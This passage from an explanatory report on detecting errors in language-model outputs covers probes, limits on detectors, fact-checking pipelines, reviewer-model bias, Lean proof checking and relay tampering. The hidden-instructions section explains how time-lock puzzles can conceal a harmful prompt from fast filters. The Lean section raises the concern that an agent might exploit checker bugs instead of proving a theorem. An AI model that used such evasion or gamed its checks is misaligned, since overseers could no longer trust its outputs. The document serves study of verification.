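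| A false fact about the subject | 42.9% | 0.867 |
| A fact about something else | 26.3% | 0.890 |

These are good results for a check that doesn't test whether the answer is true. An instruction to answer wrongly is especially easy to detect, perhaps because many wrong answers would satisfy it and the model isn't much more likely to give one than another.

False facts are a harder case because they give the model a specific wrong answer to copy. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was the easiest to fool, and answered about 70% of the questions wrong after reading a false fact. Its uncertainty also gave the least warning, since its average entropy over possible next tokens fell slightly on all three question sets (from 0.26 to 0.23 on one of them). A rule that flags high uncertainty would have missed many of these wrong answers.

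The AUROC figures are also likely to be lower in practice. Users won't know which kind of interference to expect, and a single classifier for all three kinds did worse than the specialized ones. The model could answer all the ordinary questions in the test. A hard question without interference could also raise uncertainty, and the classifier might wrongly flag it as an attack.

### Probes

Repeated sampling is a way to infer the model's uncertainty from its answers, while a probe is meant to measure it directly from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Manakul and colleagues mention an early example from 2023, when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on activations to predict whether a sentence was true.

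Training a simple probe takes a set of questions with known answers. The model answers each one, and software saves the activations from one layer, often at the last token. Someone marks each answer right or wrong. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

probability of an error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With only two activations, h = (1.2, −0.5), w = (0.8, −1.0) and b = −0.4, the sum is 0.96 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 1.06, and the probability of an error is about 0.74. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation still takes very little computation compared with generating the answer, and a trained probe needs no extra samples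 from the model.

A probe can also score each token as the model generates it, which suits long replies. Liang and Wang's detector, which did much better than per-token perplexity on long answers, was a probe of this kind. Its AUROC of 0.95 is well above any semantic entropy result in this section, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and the figure comes from one fairly small model.

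Probes have more trouble with new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on each model's final activations. The probes worked well on questions like those in their training set but worse on a different set of questions. Their average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, which needs no training examples. A probe may learn features of difficult trivia instead of a general sign of error, and those features may be missing from a contract or a medical note.

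Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues found something similar with a probe that read only the question and predicted whether the model could solve it. On mathematics, it scored 0.70 and 0.71 for two small Qwen3 models. On science questions, probes and small add-on modules scored only 0.51 to 0.56. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if solvable and unsolvable questions were equally common. Reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model's own weights by rewarding correct predictions, reached 0.84 to 0.85 on mathematics and 0.66 to 0.67 on science. Every method did worse on science, so the low scores there don't by themselves show a failure to transfer.

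The evidence is also mixed on whether internal signals expose repeated errors. Of the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues re-tested, those that read internal signals were the best at detecting errors that no rewording corrected. But when Liew and colleagues tried two existing measures of internal activity on the stubborn errors in their study, the measures had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.76, about the same as semantic entropy. The two groups of errors differ, because Kim and colleagues count an error as persistent even if the model gives a different wrong answer to each rewording. Internal signals may help more with these varying errors than with one fixed wrong answer.

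A company that runs an open model on its own computers can train a probe on its own documents, and probably should, given the problems with transfer. Customers of a hosted model usually receive only text, sometimes with token probabilities, so the provider would have to run a probe and send the score with each reply.

Even a perfect probe would miss a change made after the model has finished writing. If the model correctly reads 4,180 euros from the printer's bill and a relay then changes the total to 4,810, the probe will still report a low risk of error, because the activations it measures come from the correct answer. The relay can also change the probe's score.

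## Limits on any detector, and the cost of false alarms

A better detector could catch some of the errors that perplexity, repeated questions and probes miss, but every detector is limited by the information it has. If a detector sees only the output, its limit depends on how much the distributions of good and bad outputs overlap.

Write p_good(x) for the probability that a good output is the text x, and p_bad(x) for the probability that a bad output is that text. A detector flags some set S of possible texts. Its detection rate is the sum of p_bad over S, and its false alarm rate is the sum of p_good over S. Subtracting one from the other gives:

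detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ (p_bad(x) − p_good(x)), summed over the texts in S

A text widens this gap if it is more common among bad outputs and narrows it if it is more common among good ones. The gap is therefore widest when the detector flags exactly the texts that are more common among bad outputs. That widest gap is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |p_bad(x) − p_good(x)|, summed over all texts

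The formula halves the sum because the sum counts the total difference twice. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if some texts are more likely among bad outputs than among good ones, the other texts must be less likely by the same total. D is 0 when the two groups have identical probabilities and 1 when no text occurs in both.

Here is an invented example in which a detector can recognize only three kinds of reply:

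| Kind of reply | Share of good replies | Share of bad replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Expresses doubt | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Contradicts itself | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

D is half the sum of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.10. Flagging every reply that expresses doubt or contradicts itself flags 30% of the bad replies and 20% of the good ones, and no rule can produce a gap larger than these 10 points. If a company tolerates a false alarm rate of only 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of the bad replies when D is 0.10. The best rule in this example catches only 2%, by flagging a random fifth of the replies that contradict themselves.

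*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the matching upper limit for AUROC, ½ + D − D²/2, which is about 0.6 when the distance D is 0.1. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the limit as an error rate. If good and bad outputs are equally common, even the best detector misjudges at least ½(1 − D) of them, which is 45% at the same distance, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both works are about telling AI text from human text, but the same reasoning applies to any two groups.

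Nobody knows these probabilities for real replies, so a company can't calculate D directly, but it can get a minimum by subtracting a working test's false alarm rate from its detection rate. The arithmetic check on shop receipts caught 46% of the bad records with a false alarm rate of 4%, so D for those records must be at least 0.42.

### What changes when the detector sees more

Extra information can't lower the distance, because a detector can ignore it, and sometimes it raises the distance a great deal. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask for Australia's capital and half for its largest city. Good answers are "Canberra" for the capital and "Sydney" for the largest city, and bad answers swap them. Each name then makes up half the good answers and half the bad ones, so the distance is 0 for a detector given only the answer. It is 1 for a detector also given the question.

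A source document also helps detect errors, since only the correct invoice totals match the bill. A provider's signature can be used to check whether a relay changed a reply, but not whether the model hallucinated it.

Having several outputs from the same source also helps. Suppose the "bad" column in the table describes a faulty server and the "good" column a healthy one. Out of 400 replies, the healthy server would produce about 80 that express doubt or contradict themselves, and the faulty one about 120. Chance usually moves either count by only 8 or 9, so the two servers are easy to tell apart even though no single reply reveals much. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed at roughly 1/D² times a factor that grows with the accuracy required, so halving the distance D quadruples the number. Their calculation assumes independent samples. It doesn't help with a single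 wrong total in a batch of correct ones, or with a model that repeats the same mistake every time.

A distance of 1 also doesn't make detection easy, because the formula describes an ideal detector that has access to the probability of every text in each group. Someone who has never learned the capital of Australia gains little from seeing the question when judging an answer. A real detector has to learn which statements are false, with limited computation.

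### What a detector can learn from examples

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied what a detector can learn from examples alone. They use "language" to mean a possible set of true statements. The detector has a list of languages, L₁, L₂ and so on, and one of them, K, contains exactly the statements that are actually true. G is the set of everything the model can output, and the model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.

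At each step, the detector receives a true statement, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any language on the list, and then it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if every guess after some finite number of steps is correct.

Detecting hallucinations can be impossible when the detector sees only genuine examples. Suppose a supplier numbers its invoices 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either stops at some last number or never stops. A model can produce any invoice number, so it hallucinates if the supplier stops. If the supplier never stops, the detector must at some point conclude that the model doesn't hallucinate, perhaps after seeing 1 to 3,000. But a supplier that stopped at 3,000 could have produced the same examples. If only repeats follow, the detector must eventually change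 its answer, and if 3,001 and later numbers then keep appearing, it must eventually change back. Someone who controls the order of the examples can make the detector keep changing its answer forever.

E. Mark Gold described this difficulty in 1967. As *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains, a learner that sees only positive examples can't distinguish a language from a larger one that contains it. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting hallucination from true statements is exactly as hard as Gold's problem of identifying the language. The proof has two halves:

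- A detector that can identify K can also detect hallucination. It works out K and then checks a growing list of the model's possible outputs against it.
- A method that detects hallucination can also identify K. The learner treats each language on the list as if it were a model's output. It rejects a language that lacks a true statement it has seen, and the detector rejects any language that contains a false one. The first language to survive both tests is eventually K.

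Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every language on the list has a finite set of statements that no smaller language on the list also contains. The unlimited invoice numbers fail this condition, because any finite set of them also fits a supplier that stopped later. Identification is possible when each language consists of the multiples of one number, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the language. In the multiples of 6, for example, the number 6 alone meets Angluin's condition. Karbasi and colleagues use this example and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it, but the mistake doesn't affect their proofs.

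Detection becomes possible with labeled false examples. The detector eventually receives every possible statement, marked true or false. For each false statement, it checks whether the model can produce it and, if so, reports that the model hallucinates. If the supplier stopped at 3,000, for example, the number 3,001 eventually appears marked false, and the detector can check whether the model produces it. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every list of languages in their setting.

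### From the limit to a usable number of labels

The rule in the proof of the positive result amounts to a list of known errors, so it can't detect a false statement before someone has labeled it. It also tests whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a company usually wants to know whether a particular reply is false.

*Why Code, Why Now* points out that "in the limit" refers to the number of examples, not to time, and the theorem sets no maximum on that number. Until the detector finds a false statement that the model can produce, its current answer could still change. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, how much computation it takes and what happens when some labels are wrong.

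Wrong labels could be a serious problem. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a related setting in which each example pairs a true statement with a false one, without marking which is which. Learners can sometimes tolerate a finite number of corrupted pairs. If the number can grow without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two candidate languages impossible to tell apart. Human labelers who make occasional mistakes also make more of them as they label more examples, but these are probably less damaging than mistakes an adversary chooses.

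Practical detectors need a limited number of labels because they look for patterns and don't require an example of every false statement. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that two trained detectors came close to their best performance with about 250 labeled answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. A third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a text classifier on a different collection and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.95 with all 21,000. A company training a detector should therefore expect to label a few hundred to several thousand examples, and should test the detector on new ones before relying on it.

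Some facts have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. A detector can't use a thousand correctly labeled birthdays to check the next person's, so it needs a record of that person's birthday. The negative theorem covers only detectors that learn from examples and have no source to consult, so it doesn't rule out a detector that has such a record.

### Hidden instructions that a fast filter can't find

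Even when the evidence is in the text, finding it can take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that some harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

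In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when a number is squared many times and then divided by n, the product of two secret primes. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, the remainders after each of ten squarings are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and an enormous number of squarings, the puzzle's maker can still use the shortcut, but everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another.

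An attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to a puzzle, producing a string that looks random. The attacker then uses this string as the random numbers for sampling tokens from a language model, which generates an ordinary-looking prompt. The receiving model recovers the string from the prompt's tokens, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the receiving model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The total variation distance between these prompts and harmless ones is close to 1, since the receiving model can tell them apart, but the filter can't use that difference.

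Ball and colleagues designed the receiving model to look for such puzzles, and they acknowledge that this behavior may be contrived. They proved that models like this can exist, not that they are common or that any current model is one. In a stronger version, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and even a filter with more computing power than the model fails.

Their result about outputs matters more for someone checking replies, but it requires even more unusual conditions. For any model, they construct a second model whose outputs no practical filter can distinguish from those of the first, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They also construct a measure of harm that counts an output as harmful when a puzzle hidden in its token choices contains a harmful message. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure while in use. A wrong invoice total doesn't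 fit these conditions, because anyone with the bill can check it. The result is more relevant to outputs whose harm appears only after someone acts on them, such as a complex business plan.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches most bad outputs and flags few good ones can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, with a detector that catches 80% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones. It catches 80 of the 100 bad outputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are real.

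The result changes a lot when errors are more common, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Share of passed outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |

When 1% of outputs are bad, the detector is still useful. Only 0.2% of the outputs that pass are bad, and a person has to look at only 575 outputs instead of 10,000. When 50% are bad, nearly every alarm is real, but about one in six of the outputs that pass is bad, so it would be unwise to trust them.

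When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching additional errors does. Schnell calculates that when 1% of items are bad, about 16% of alarms are real for a detector with a 95% detection rate and the same 5% false alarm rate, only slightly better than the 14% above. Keeping detection at 80% and cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share to 45%.

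Requiring two detectors to agree can cut false alarms. If two detectors with the original rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag 64 of the bad outputs and about 25 of the good ones, so 72% of the joint alarms would be real. Together they would miss 16 more errors than either would alone. If both detectors responded to the same feature, such as awkward wording, requiring agreement would remove far fewer false alarms.

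### Setting a threshold from the cost of each mistake

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed error and p the probability that a given output is bad. Flagging the output risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and passing it risks p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs 2 euros in clerk time and a missed error costs 100 euros, the company should flag any output with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. Most alarms at that threshold may well be false, but the check can still save money.

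This rule requires a real probability, which many detectors don't supply. Schnell notes that a figure such as "98%" may be a rescaled model score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look suspicious. Even if a score was an accurate probability on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad items, it can be far too high where bad items are rare.

A company can avoid the problem by measuring the detection and false alarm rates at several thresholds on labeled outputs of its own, and then adding up the costs. In this example, 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, a false alarm costs 2 euros, and the detector's rates are invented:

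| Policy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Total if a miss costs €10 | Total if a miss costs €100 | Total if a miss costs €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | €1,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| High threshold | 50% | 1% | **€698** | €5,198 | €50,198 |
| Middle threshold | 80% | 5% | €1,190 | **€2,990** | €20,990 |
| Low threshold | 95% | 25% | €5,000 | €5,450 | **€9,950** |
| A person reviews everything | 100% | 100% | €19,800 | €19,800 | €19,800 |

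The best threshold falls as misses become more expensive. A badly chosen threshold can cost more than using no detector. For example, the middle threshold costs more than checking nothing when a miss costs 10 euros, and more than reviewing everything when a miss costs 1,000 euros. These totals exclude the cost of running the detector and of reviewing real errors, and are based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer always recognizes an error.

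How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged output. *RODS* (2025), which detects and corrects faulty images from an image generator, caught close to 80% of them with a false alarm rate just under 20%. If faults were rare, a human reviewer would see far more false alarms than real faults at that rate. But RODS corrects flagged images automatically, and its developers found that correcting a normal image did not make it worse. Similarly, a false alarm on an invoice does far less harm if it triggers an automatic rereading than if it holds up a payment.

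A detector's published false alarm rate is a poor guide to its rate in a new setting. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, apparently because the detectors relied on low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. Another group built detectors for essays from one graduate admissions exam and reported almost no errors and no bias against non-native writers. Both results are old, but they are a good reason to measure the rate again after the model or the documents change.

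## Checking claims against sources, tests and reviewer models

A detector with access to a source can catch errors that the text alone doesn't reveal. But giving a model a source doesn't by itself prevent such errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how well models summarize a given document. The latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates on it from 6.5% to 19.2%.

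Most fact-checkers for long answers work in three stages. They split the answer into single claims, retrieve evidence for each claim, and judge whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does neither. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, includes a sentence that shows how this works. It states that in February 2024 the UK's competition authority, the CMA, accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. That makes three claims:

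| Claim | What the CMA's own page shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The CMA accepted commitments from Amazon | It published a decision on commitments | Supported |
| The CMA closed its investigation | It closed the case the same day | Supported |
| Both happened in February 2024 | Both happened on November 3 | Contradicted |

Each stage could miss the wrong date. The splitting step might drop the date and keep two true claims. The search might find only a news story about the opening of the case, which doesn't give the closing date, or another AI-written report that repeats February. Even with the right page, the judging model might mark the date as supported because the page confirms that the CMA closed the case.

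The AI report cited this page, so its citation would have passed a check that the link works. Such a check can also reject a true claim. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a web page that never existed.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The best-known early systems, FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024), check claims one at a time. *EAVer* (2026) criticizes them for high costs and for repeating searches on related claims. Its system groups related claims and searches only when the checking model is unsure. This reduces searching, but the system could miss errors when the checking model is confident and wrong.

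Splitting an answer into claims is fairly reliable when a capable model does it. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages of veterinary advice, but no missing claims. A smaller model did worse in *MedRAGChecker* (2026). Of 50 sets of medical claims, 12 had one fact split into several redundant claims, eight had separate facts merged, and three had a claim that was not in the answer.

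Missing claims are the most serious problem. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster checker that extracts and judges claims in one step, omitted claims in about 29% of the cases that people reviewed. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out that a verifier can't restore something the extraction step never selected. As a simple safeguard, software can list every name, number and date in the answer that is missing from the extracted claims.

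### Finding evidence and judging it

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They had a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, check 293 claims twice. It first searched a small store containing only evidence the human annotators had used, then the full collection, which was about 20 million passages for the two Wikipedia sets.

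| Set of claims | Accuracy with the small store | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (based on Wikipedia) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (based on Wikipedia, written to be difficult) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 65% | 36% |

With the small store, the model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which it had complete evidence. One error was on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. In other cases it skipped a simple step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage.

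The full collection caused a more worrying error, in which the model gave definite verdicts based on related but inconclusive pages. This accounted for nearly all the model's mistakes on the 65 Wikipedia claims that the annotators had marked as impossible to settle. It handled 49 of them correctly with the small store and only 14 with the full one. A plausible invented claim will often have related pages too. An agent that ran its own searches used about 8 to 11 model calls per claim and did not clearly improve the results.

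A stronger model could probably score higher than these accuracy figures, although Pavlíček and colleagues saw unnecessary abstentions in all ten models they compared, including one with 122 billion parameters. On the real-world claims, even the 65% is lower than the 66% a model would score by answering "refuted" every time.

Checkers that read whole documents do better than those that rely on search snippets. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, compared several on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports, about 39% of which lacked support. Their published figures work out to roughly these rates for catching the unsupported sentences:

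| Checker and model | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% |
| VeriScore, GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 76% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% |

SAFE and VeriScore wrongly flag most good sentences because a snippet rarely contains the necessary detail. GPT-Researcher accepts almost any claim on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval asks follow-up questions about each document, which seems to help a lot, but the comparison somewhat favors it because experts revised the labels in the answer key after reading its arguments. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten claims together reduced this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

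A claim may be true even if a checker finds no evidence for it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share that it contradicted stayed under 2%. The developers conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That seems too strong, because the claims that evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted may include false ones.

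### Planted errors in HaluCheck

A reviewer model with no source to check has to rely on what it learned in training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of clean and altered texts in English and Chinese. Three models altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions by swapping names, shifting numbers or inventing details. One obvious change moved a music duo from Tel Aviv to Reykjavik, while a subtle one changed the year a song was written from 1941 to 1942. The altered texts were still fluent, with an average perplexity of 12.1 in English, compared with 11.1 for the clean texts.

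HaluCheck also includes records of agents at work. In these, the models altered one step and rewrote the later steps to match. In one, a database returns an author's ID as 5, but the agent reports it as 8.

Fourteen models then judged whether each text contained an error. An answer of "uncertain" earned half credit, so guessing and constant doubt would both score about 50%. For the passages, the models also had to quote the wrong words and correct them. These are some of the English results:

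| Model | Correct verdict, passages | Locating the wrong words (F1) | Located errors corrected | Correct verdict, agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% | 66.6% |

Many of the models were too quick to report an error. On average they caught about 82% of the altered passages, but their overall accuracy was about 65%. Since half the passages were clean, they must have wrongly flagged about half of those, counting "uncertain" as half a flag. They caught subtle alterations slightly more often than moderate ones, perhaps because some of the subtle ones also included an invented detail.

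Stronger models were often better at expressing uncertainty. When an English article described something that doesn't exist, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time and flagged an error the other 7%, so it never treated an invented subject as real.

Scores on agent records are a weaker guide to how models perform in practice. On the Chinese records, most models scored close to 50%, but people who inspected a sample of those records judged only 84% of the alterations valid. Across the 14 models, accuracy on naturally occurring errors had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on English passages, but only 0.17 with accuracy on agent records.

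Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve detection. Reasoning before answering helped five Qwen3 models find and correct errors in the passages. One model, for example, recalled that Samsung televisions run Tizen and that webOS belongs to LG. But reasoning also made the models less likely to express doubt about invented subjects. Adding web search results generally helped more, especially for weaker models, though some of these still did worse than the best models without search. Fine-tuning two small models on 5,000 examples improved their HaluCheck scores. On outside tests, the gains carried over to Chinese text, but performance fell on English text and agent records, apparently because the models had learned what HaluCheck's errors look like more than how to find errors in general.

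### Reviewer models and polished wrong answers

Companies also use reviewer models to grade answers or choose the better of two. The models' judgments depend on presentation as well as content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five reviewer models strongly favored text with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

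Length, confidence and apparent authority can have similar effects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives the example of a short correct answer, "3.8 > 3.11", and a longer wrong one that begins "As we all know, in mathematics". It also cites earlier evidence that fake references sway both models and people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that "definitely X" may score higher than a more accurate but hedged answer. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored answers labeled as an expert's over those labeled as a language model's, without acknowledging the label's influence.

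There is less evidence on how often polish makes a reviewer prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The markdown test used identical content, so it shows only that style can decide between answers that are otherwise equal. But a reviewer that can't tell which of two answers is correct may be in much the same position, so style could decide its choice too.

The bias also varies with the task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only a weak correlation, at most 0.15, between length and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialized models but didn't score higher for being longer.

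*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends scoring against a written list of criteria, adjusting for length, randomizing the order of the answers and using a reviewer from a different model family. Removing the formatting before grading also makes sense. A company can measure the reviewer's remaining bias toward polished answers by planting errors in some good answers, polishing the wrong versions and counting how often the reviewer prefers them.

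### Recomputing, running and looking up

Some checks ignore style altogether. A calculator adds 3,800 and 380 in the same way however confidently a cover note gives the total as 4,810. Each check of this kind answers a narrow question:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a sum | The figures agree with one another | All of them may come from a false bill |
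| Look up a record | The reply matches the record | The record may be out of date or mistaken |
| Run code on tests | The code gives the expected results for those inputs | Its results for any other input |
| Check a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not say what its author meant |

Suppose a model writes a program that adds tax by multiplying the net amount by 1.1. The program passes two tests, turning 3,800 into 4,180 and 500 into 550. If a 5% rate applies to books, the program will calculate the wrong tax on them, but neither these tests nor more of the same kind would reveal the error. If the model also wrote the tests, they may contain the same false assumption as the program.

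Random tests allow a more precise conclusion. If a program fails on a share p of bills, it passes n randomly chosen bills in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 straight passes make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. This conclusion applies only to bills like those in the sample. It doesn't cover deliberate tampering, since an attacker can alter code in ways its tests don't check.

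### The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing them one by one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians.

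In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, but the statement it proves takes up one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it in Lean's own notation. In ordinary mathematical notation it reads:

`ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ⇒ Re(s) = ½`

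In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, other than 1 and the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The statement existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

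In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release. They confirmed four things:

1. The statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
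3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland also confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another took just over three. Two older checkers stopped with an explicit error because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof.

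None of this required the proof to be readable. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a 265-page draft explanation for human readers. The explanation still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses, but the Lean proof doesn't have those gaps. For almost any other kind of model output, a reader who couldn't follow the argument would have little reason to trust it.

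A proof checker is also software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's core and other checkers, and the worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Breitner's checker, con-leche, was among those that accepted the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false one.

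A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

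A formal proof can also establish less than the accompanying text claims. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena guide, the code for around 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

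The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case in this respect, because its statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already vetted. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom's formal proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

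## Verifying which model answered and whether the reply was changed

When a reply contains no source to look up or sum to recompute, a company can at least check its provenance, meaning evidence of which model produced it and whether anything changed it on the way. Provenance matters most for traffic that passes through a relay, a service between the user's software and the model provider.

Relays are popular because they often charge less than the provider, accept more kinds of payment and offer models from many companies through one connection. Some people use them to reach models unavailable in their region. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay service. Of the 25 that could in principle connect to a service of the user's choice, 23 let users choose the service or supply their own credentials.

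### Why encryption doesn't stop a relay from editing replies

Suppose the accounts software sends the printer's bill to a model through a relay:

1. The software encrypts the request and sends it to the relay.
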